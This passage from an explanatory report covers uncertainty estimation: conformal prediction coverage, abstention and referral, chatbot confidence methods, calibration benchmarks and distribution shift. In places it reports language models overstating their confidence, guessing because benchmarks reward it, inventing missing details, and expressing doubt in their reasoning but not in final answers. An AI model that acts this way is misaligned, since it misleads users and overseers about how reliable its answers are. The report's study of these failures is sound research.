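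*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that a simple adjustment to split conformal methods can fix this problem by guaranteeing coverage, with high probability, for the particular held-out sample a company has. For example, if the company uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that true coverage is below 90% drops to 2.5%, but the lists get longer.

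The guarantee averages over customers, which is harder to fix. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is 90%, so a 90% guarantee still holds.

Coverage can also differ by outcome. Suppose a lender promises 90% coverage and 8% of its borrowers default. If it returned the single answer "will repay" for everyone, its sets would contain the true outcome for 92% of borrowers overall, but for none of those who default.

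Short lists are probably the most worrying for a consumer, because a single answer looks certain. Suppose the symptom checker gives 600 patients one cause and 400 patients several. If the single cause is right for 510 of the 600 and the longer lists include the true cause for 390 of the 400, overall coverage is 90%, but 15% of the patients who got a single answer got a wrong one.

### Why no method can promise 90% to each customer

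Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who tells a patient to expect her blood pressure to fall by 10 to 15 points. If such ranges are guaranteed to be right 95% of the time on average across patients, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older ones. The patient would want conditional coverage, which here means a 95% chance that the range is right for someone with her age, history and symptoms.

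Earlier theorems, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that if a method guarantees conditional coverage whatever the distribution of the data, its ranges must have infinite expected length for almost every patient. The exceptions are patients whose combination of characteristics is common enough to recur exactly, as it might on a form with only a few tick boxes. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that when the answers are categories instead of numbers, the only general solution is to return every category.

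The records probably contain nobody exactly like this patient. Doctors would normally assume that similar patients respond similarly, but a guarantee without assumptions can't rely on that. It has to hold even if people with her exact characteristics respond in a way nobody has ever seen, and only an unlimited range covers every such response.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use 99.5% prediction sets for everyone. If the sets miss the truth for only 0.5% of all patients, then even if every miss falls in one such group, the miss rate there is at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. But 99.5% sets are usually very wide, and the researchers proved that no method can do essentially better. For groups as small as 1% of the population, the level rises to 99.95%, and the rule in step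 3 then needs at least 1,999 held-out cases to give a finite threshold.

The proof assumes that coverage must hold for every possible group, including groups of people with nothing in common. A company can get narrower ranges by requiring coverage only for groups it specifies, such as patients who are similar by some chosen measure. The ranges widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

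### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to run the procedure separately for each group, using that group's own held-out cases and threshold. Each group then has a 90% guarantee, but only on average across the cases in that group. If a group has fewer than nine held-out cases, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the set must include every answer.

A lender can do the same for each outcome, setting one threshold from past defaulters and another from past repayers. Its sets would then include "will default" for at least 90% of the borrowers who go on to default. To get 99 defaulters at a default rate of 8%, it needs records of about 1,240 loans. If its model separates the two outcomes poorly, many applicants will get a set containing both, which correctly reflects the model's uncertainty but doesn't help anyone decide.

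Using a separate threshold for each group is awkward when groups overlap, since a borrower can be both a renter and under 30. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) treats split conformal prediction as a regression that fits a single constant, the threshold, and generalizes it so that the threshold can depend on a customer's characteristics.

Adaptive prediction sets change the score instead. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simple score used above gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. The adaptive score is the probability of the true answer plus the probabilities of all the answers ranked above it. If a patient's possible causes have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the second is the true one, the score is 0.80. For a new patient, the system lists causes from most to least probable until their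 total probability reaches the threshold. With these probabilities and a threshold of 0.93, it would list the first three.

Adaptive sets don't guarantee coverage for hard cases, so a company has to measure it. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest checking coverage in the worst-served group and coverage among sets of each size. The second check would have shown that the symptom checker's coverage was only 85% when it gave a single answer, without anyone having to guess which patients were at risk.

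### When new cases differ from old ones

Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability that these guarantees depend on. For example, a 90% guarantee based on a lender's past loans doesn't extend to the kinds of applicants the lender used to refuse.

When only the mix of customers changes, weighting can restore the guarantee. Suppose half the held-out borrowers applied online and half in a branch, but 95% of new applicants apply online. The lender counts each online case 1.9 times and each branch case 0.1 times before setting the threshold. This works if the weights are right and if borrowers with the same file are still as likely to default as before, so it fails in a recession, when they default more often.

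Engineers can respond to such changes by giving recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates present a theorem that limits how far coverage can then fall, but the limit depends on how much the old and new distributions differ, which nobody knows. In their test on temperature forecasts, a threshold based only on recent cases recovered quickly after an abrupt change in the data. But a forecaster soon learns the actual temperature, while a mortgage lender may wait years to learn who defaulted, and by then the recession may be over.

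### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

Showing several answers helps only if the customer can act on them. Often it makes more sense for the system to abstain and refer the case to staff, answering only when its confidence score is above a threshold. The idea of abstaining dates from the 1950s, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks.

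The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered, for every possible threshold. "Coverage" here means the share answered, not how often a prediction set contains the truth. If confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the system answers fewer cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A company can fix the error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share answered and make the error rate as low as possible.

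Suppose a symptom checker would be right for 900 of 1,000 users and wrong for 100. The company has enough nurses to handle 20% of cases, so it refers the 200 users whose answers have the lowest confidence scores from the checker.

| How well confidence separates right from wrong | Errors among the 200 referred | Errors among the 800 answered | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 100 | 0 | 0% |
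| Fairly well | 60 | 40 | 5% |
| Not at all | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Backwards | 0 | 100 | 12.5% |

Accuracy, workload and the number of users are the same in every row, so the result depends only on failure detection, not on calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives everyone the same confidence would refer users at random. A model that gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would refer every mistake, even though its ECE would be poor, at about 0.11. Calibration does matter if the rule is to refer anyone below 80% confidence, because the second model would then refer nobody.

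The accuracy gain from abstention is limited, even if the system perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If a fraction a of all answers would be right and the system answers a fraction c of cases, its accuracy on those cases can't exceed a/c. A symptom checker that would be right in 70% of all cases and refers 20% of them can reach at most 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%, on the rest.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies why real systems don't reach this limit. Some of the shortfall comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which even the best confidence score can't remove. The rest comes from models too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, imperfect training and distribution shift.

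In the same study, recalibrating three networks with temperature scaling improved their ECE on photographs in 100 classes but left the shortfall largely unchanged, because temperature scaling barely changes how cases rank by uncertainty. Deep ensembles reduced the shortfall most, because averaging several networks does change that ranking. This reduction is a better reason for a company to pay for an ensemble than improved calibration, which fitting a single temperature can often achieve.

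Rabanser and Papernot suggest a useful test of whether a model's ranking of its answers by confidence can improve. Engineers train a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts these errors better than the first model's confidence score does, the score is missing available information.

Their analysis counts all mistakes equally, which a symptom checker shouldn't. Telling someone with a heart attack to rest at home is far worse than sending someone with indigestion to hospital. The total number of errors also depends on how often the nurses are wrong, and cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. In the table's second row, 40 errors remain among answered cases. If the nurses get a quarter of the 200 referred cases wrong, they add 50, and the service makes 90 errors instead of the 100 it would have made without nurses.

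### Guaranteeing an error rate

Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee the accuracy of answered cases, as the 15% error rate on single answers showed. Geifman and El-Yaniv built a procedure to limit the error rate on those cases. The company chooses a maximum error rate and a small probability of exceeding it. The procedure tries different thresholds on labelled cases, computes an upper limit on the true error rate at each one, and looks for the threshold that lets the model answer the most cases while keeping that limit at or below the chosen maximum.

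The upper limit accounts for chance in the sample. Suppose the symptom checker answers 800 labelled cases and gets 40 wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 6.5%, so the company can't promise 5% yet and has to refer more people. Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, and the procedure also corrects for that.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested abstention on a network that classified 93.5% of small photographs correctly. They set a 1% limit on its error rate for the cases it answered, with a 0.1% chance of exceeding that limit. The network answered 79% of new cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. They used the top softmax probability as the confidence score because it had matched or beaten Monte Carlo dropout. On ImageNet, when 60% of images were answered, the error rate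 was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

These results are for photographs, and the guarantee again assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital. The more the images differed from the training data, the further the networks fell short of the ideal curve, because they were confident about more of their mistakes. A company that relies on referral for safety could lose much of that protection when its customers change, and it may not see the loss in the share of cases it refers. Abstention can also be misused deliberately. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) showed that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high.

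### Prediction sets for text

For a multiple-choice question, a language model's prediction set is a list of options, and the procedure stays the same. Open-ended advice has no fixed list of answers, so engineers have to decide what the guarantee applies to.

A prediction set for a language model can consist of several sampled replies to a question, with a guarantee that at least one is acceptable with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If each sample independently has a 30% chance of being acceptable, reaching 90% takes seven samples. Someone who asked whether to cash in a pension would then have seven replies, which might contradict each other, and no indication of which to trust. If the model never produces an acceptable reply to 15% of questions, no number of samples can reach 90% across all questions.

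The alternative is to delete doubtful claims and promise that everything left is true. Engineers split each reply into separate claims, score the model's confidence in each, and use labelled questions to set the cut-off for deletion. Angelopoulos and Bates describe conformal risk control, a more general version of conformal prediction that fits this case. It limits the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Here the loss is 1 if a reply still contains a false claim and 0 otherwise.

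Suppose a reply about pensions makes eight claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all eight are true is about 66%. If the model can't identify which claims are doubtful, it has to cut the reply to two claims to guarantee a 90% chance that everything in it is true. With better failure detection, it can keep more. An empty reply also meets this guarantee, because it contains no false claims. The claims most likely to be kept are safe generalities, such as that pension income may be taxable, while the figure or deadline the person needed may be removed.

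In both versions, the people who labelled the held-out replies decided what counts as "acceptable" or "true". The guarantee doesn't cover whether a reply is complete, whether it suits the person's circumstances, or whose interests it serves. It also applies only to the same model and to questions like those in the labelled set. If the company updates its chatbot, the old scores no longer apply and someone has to label replies again.

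A language model can also abstain, even after it has started writing. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies models that can stop at any token, so a chatbot could stop halfway through a tax calculation if its reasoning begins to look unreliable.

### Referral in practice

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images independently. The AI system labelled an examination "normal" when it classified it as clear with high confidence. When it classified an examination as suspicious with high confidence but a radiologist had judged the images clear, it prompted the radiologist to look again. It abstained on examinations it could not classify either way with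 high confidence.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI support and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Requests to look again led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The system's confidence separated cases well. It labelled 57% of all examinations normal, and these included only 45 (1.6%) of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found. That count excludes cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed.

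The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI system for each examination. They used it more often for examinations it had labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but the gap in detection was much smaller before the adjustment, at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 compared with 6.0. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the system. The result is still encouraging because the study was large and took place in ordinary clinics.

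But radiologists still read every examination, including those labelled normal, so the study didn't test abstention in the full sense, where nobody checks the confident answers. When the researchers simulated this by treating every examination labelled normal as final, detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a retrospective study that preceded the German trial of the system, cites less favourable earlier work, in which letting AI clear a large share of examinations risked missing too many cancers.

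A lender that refers uncertain cases for review can't check whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, whereas a biopsy shows whether a woman recalled after screening has cancer.

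## How can a chatbot's confidence be estimated?

A company needs a confidence score for what a chatbot writes if it wants to refer doubtful questions to staff or delete doubtful claims from a reply. A classifier produces a confidence score automatically, but a chatbot's softmax assigns probabilities only to tokens. Engineers have to estimate the chance that an answer is correct from those probabilities, from the chatbot's replies or from signals inside the network.

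### Why free text is harder than classification

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot how long they have to return a kettle. "You have 14 days" and "You can send it back within two weeks" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them and many other phrasings, so each phrasing can be improbable even if nearly all of them give the same answer.

Longer replies also tend to have lower probabilities, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token reply has a probability of 35% and a twenty-token reply only 12%. Engineers often average over the tokens instead, which gives both replies the same score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* because it has worked in practice, though they say it has little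 theoretical justification.

Longer replies also contain several claims, and a single confidence score for the whole reply doesn't show the reader which claim to check. In the earlier example of a pension reply with eight claims, seven might be right and the eighth might give the wrong deadline.

### Token probabilities

The method that adds the least computation, almost none, uses the probabilities the model computed while writing. Confidence is low if many tokens had similar probabilities at the points that matter. The provider has to share these probabilities, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. The method suits single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, because their wording can't vary.

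The probability a model assigns to its answer works less well as a measure of confidence when the model reasons in writing first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the reasoning may already name an answer, such as option C. The model then assigns a very high probability to C as its final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

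### Verbalised confidence

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The probability or hedge it writes in response is called verbalised confidence. This method works with any chatbot and takes only one reply. But the model generates this response as it does any other text, so it may reflect how people usually talk about confidence more than how often the model is right. On one task, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, the kind of round number people tend to give, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

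A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true, given other answers it has generated. The confidence score is the probability of the reply "True". Because the score depends on only one token, different phrasings of an answer don't dilute it, but the method requires access to token probabilities.

### Agreement across samples and semantic entropy

Asking a chatbot the same question several times can show that it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

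Dates are easy to compare, but sentences are not. Semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues propose, first groups replies by meaning:

1. Sample about ten replies to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Compare each reply with one member of every existing group. If each implies the other in the context of the question, add the reply to that group. Otherwise, start a new group. A second language model makes these comparisons.
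3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If token probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the replies instead.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups. A high value means low confidence.

Suppose ten replies about the kettle are all worded differently, but seven mean 14 days, two mean 30 days and one means 28 days. The semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten meant 14 days, it would be zero. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish a consistent answer from a guess.

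The researchers scored each method's failure detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of question set and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.698 for P(True). The version of semantic entropy that only counts replies did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

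The models in that test, such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, are now old. P(True) improved as models got larger, so its disadvantage may have shrunk. The researchers also withheld the reference passages that accompany some of the questions, because models that had them made too few mistakes to study. A bank's chatbot that looks up the bank's own documents is closer to the easier condition, in which models had the passages.

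For longer text, they had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and checked 150 claims from them by hand. A model turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how well the new answers agreed with each other and with the claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true, but it takes much more computation. With two questions per claim, the eight-claim pension reply would need 48 extra answers, plus the comparisons between them.

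Grouping can also go wrong. In one example, some replies gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty, though all the replies were right. More seriously, the method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because consistent replies have low entropy whether they are true or false.

### Probes on internal signals

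A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's internal signals to predict whether the network's answer is correct. To train one, engineers need access to those signals and a set of questions with known answers. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested several ways of estimating confidence on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time but answered only 57% of questions correctly. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554 (0.5 is chance). Probes, which predict correctness from the network's internal activations, did much better, especially those that read a middle layer. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked.

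| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | AUROC, Farquhar and colleagues | AUROC, Cacioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | One reply or several | 0.691 | 0.701 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | Several replies and a check | 0.698 | – |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | One reply | – | 0.554 |
| Semantic entropy | Text only; token probabilities optional | About ten replies and comparisons | 0.790 | – |
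| Probe | Internal signals and labelled questions | One reply | 0.687 | 0.619–0.837 |

*The two AUROC columns come from different models and questions, so only figures in the same column are comparable.*

The two studies' results on probes differ, perhaps because of their training data. Cacioli trained on 2,000 questions from the same trivia collection as the test, while Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training questions per dataset. Farquhar's team also found that a probe trained on one kind of question did worse on others. A bank that trains a probe on mortgage questions shouldn't assume it works for pension questions.

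Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but the score used is the number of correct answers among the ten. Calculating it requires an answer key, so the result doesn't show how well agreement alone would perform.

Consumers can use only the methods that work from text alone. The simplest is to ask a chatbot the same question in several new conversations and check whether the answers match.

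### How training changes calibration

A language model first learns to predict text, which favours calibration. If the model gave some set of sentences too much total probability, lowering it would improve the predictions, so training tends to remove the error. GPT-4 was later trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In OpenAI's charts, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

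A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that this happens even under ideal conditions, and the 2025 paper extends the result. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% wrong. If the model has learned nothing about a person, it might reasonably give every date a probability of 1 in 365, but the user sees one date and no probability.

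Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but that later training discourages it from doing so.

Part of that training uses people's preferences between replies. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, a model may learn to express more confidence without becoming more accurate. Token probabilities may be affected more than stated confidence. Cacioli cites work in which the confidence stated by preference-trained models was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high.

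The tests developers use to compare models also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select ones that guess.

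Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of −0.6. The same rule applied to the lender in the earlier example, with t = 0.9, because a default cost nine times what a repaid loan earned.

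OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

*The percentages are from OpenAI. The last column applies the scoring rule above.*

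The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Under the scoring rule, the newer model is well ahead. But a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both. Even after abstaining on half the questions, the newer model was right on only 46% of those it answered.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to build such thresholds into the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests of honesty would have little effect while many others reward guessing. They also propose checking whether a model abstains at the right times across several thresholds, which tests its calibration without requiring it to state a number. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake causes, but consider this impractical because the harm varies by user and application.

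### Training a model to state its confidence

Engineers can also reward accurate confidence figures directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examine several methods that do this with reinforcement learning. One of them, RLCR, uses the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty, so accurate reporting is again the best policy. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to p² − (p − c)². Even when c equals p, the remaining p² rises with accuracy, so the model gains nothing by giving bad answers and labelling them as doubtful.

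In practice, this solves only part of the problem. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with this reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The cause is the confidence figures that models write before this training starts. In three small reasoning models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high figures. Reinforcement learning can reward only the figures a model writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each figure shrinks proportionally as the model writes it less often, so a model that almost never writes 20% gets almost no feedback on when 20% would be right.

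Their solution, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 replies to each question and work out the share that are right.
2. Give each reply a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for those replies and 30% for the others.
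3. Choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that low figures are as common as high ones.
4. Train the model to write these figures, and to imitate the reasoning only in the right replies.

The extra stage improved calibration and failure detection, with similar accuracy, across 16 benchmarks and five kinds of reinforcement learning. The benchmarks cover mathematics and general reasoning, where a program can check the answers, whereas advice about a pension is much harder to grade.

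Cacioli's experiment also shows that a model needs training examples with low confidence. The registered plan was to train Gemma on confidence figures based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. But the plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so almost none of the figures were low, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

AUROC rose to 0.774 when Cacioli included every question, but this follow-up was not in the original plan and needs replication. The trained model stated either 5% or 95% confidence for nearly every answer. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, so both confidence levels were badly calibrated. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

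### How reliable are the figures chatbots state?

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions are split equally between moving objects, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that are nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right. Three of the 15 are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort.

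Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models scored worse. The comparison is a little unfair to those models, because it is harder to predict whether an answer is correct when 60% of answers are right than when 25% are. A more useful baseline is the score each model would get by stating its own overall accuracy for every question.

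| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

*Selected results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures.*

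By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence figures were useful even though it did worse than the guesser. A user would have done better to ignore Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures. The human tester gained most from varying their confidence and also had the lowest ECE, at 0.053. But the tester was a single volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, and the top three Brier scores are too close to rank.

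The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the results don't cover later models. A newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, but most were underconfident on science trivia.

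LifeEval varies the difficulty of its questions without changing their subject. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model must guess the person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. On the hardest questions, which allow an error of only one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

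Stated confidence therefore fell as questions got harder, but not by enough. People show the same pattern. For someone asking about money, stated confidence tends to be most inflated on the hardest questions, where a warning would be most useful.

### Does reasoning help?

Some of this evidence favours reasoning models. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort.

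*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when testing whether models decline to answer. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on false premises, some have no known answer and some leave out a necessary detail. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model passes if it points out the problem, expresses uncertainty or asks for the missing fact.

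The researchers compared two open models trained for reasoning with the versions they started from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and letting the models reason for longer generally made abstention worse. The models often invented the missing details. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal signals reflect whether a problem can be solved, though the models still fail to abstain.

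These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different abilities. LifeEval and ConfidenceBench require a probability for every answer. AbstentionBench tests whether a model withholds a definite answer when it should, without being prompted to do so or to give a probability, so a model can do badly on it even if it does well on the other two.

The reasoning models on LifeEval were often larger than the chat models, so reasoning may not explain their advantage. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of the same model, which gives better evidence of reasoning's effect, but they had only two such pairs, both now old. They also used a small language model to classify replies as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

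In OpenAI's comparison of two reasoning models, one abstained on 1% of questions and the other on 52%. These figures suggest that reasoning need not prevent a model from abstaining. The behavior rewarded in training may affect abstention more than whether the model reasons.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. On ConfidenceBench, the larger model in each generation had the better Brier score, but on AbstentionBench, Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights abstained about equally well.

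For financial advice, questions that lack key details matter most, such as one from the retiree who never mentions her younger spouse. In tests on one family of models, training after the text-prediction stage improved abstention on other kinds of question but not on these. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written standing instruction made models abstain more often. A company can add such an instruction without retraining the model, but the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

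## Which errors escape confidence estimates?

A confidence estimate misses an error when it rates a wrong answer as highly as a right one. This can happen because the cases have changed since training, the model assigns high probability to a mistake, the user left out a relevant fact, or someone pushed the model toward a false answer. Each cause calls for a different check. For instance, asking a chatbot the same question ten times can reveal a guess, but not a relevant fact the user left out.

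### When the cases change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks, then measured accuracy and calibration as the test data moved further from the training data. They rotated handwritten digits, distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths each, and gave text classifiers topics from outside the training set. For a model that predicts clicks on online adverts, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones, which roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear in a company's records.

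| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Advert clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% (28.8%) | 10.2% (16.4%) | 9.7% (13.5%) |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% (18.0%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 11.3% (14.9%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% (17.4%) | 4.3% (10.9%) | 8.5% (11.6%) |
| Deep ensemble, 10 networks | 3.7% (11.0%) | 3.2% (5.3%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

*ECE on shifted data, from Ovadia and colleagues. The first figure is the median over the shifted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the figure in brackets.*

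Every method got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually didn't mean good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well under mild shifts, but on photographs it fell behind dropout and ensembles as the shifts grew stronger. Ensembles did best overall, with the lowest median Brier score on all three datasets in the table. Doubling the width of a single network did not make it as robust as an ensemble. Dropout's low ECE on ImageNet is less impressive than it looks, because its Brier score there was worse than the uncorrected network's.

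The advert data are the closest to a lender's records, since they consist of numbers and categories. On these data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction, probably because the network was slightly underconfident on familiar data, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence before its accuracy fell. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its ECE was no better than a single network's.

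Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes a company meets in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners, different patient populations and photographs from new locations. Ensembles still improved calibration, whatever other method the researchers combined them with. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Several recent methods designed for shifted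 data were not clearly better than simple ones.

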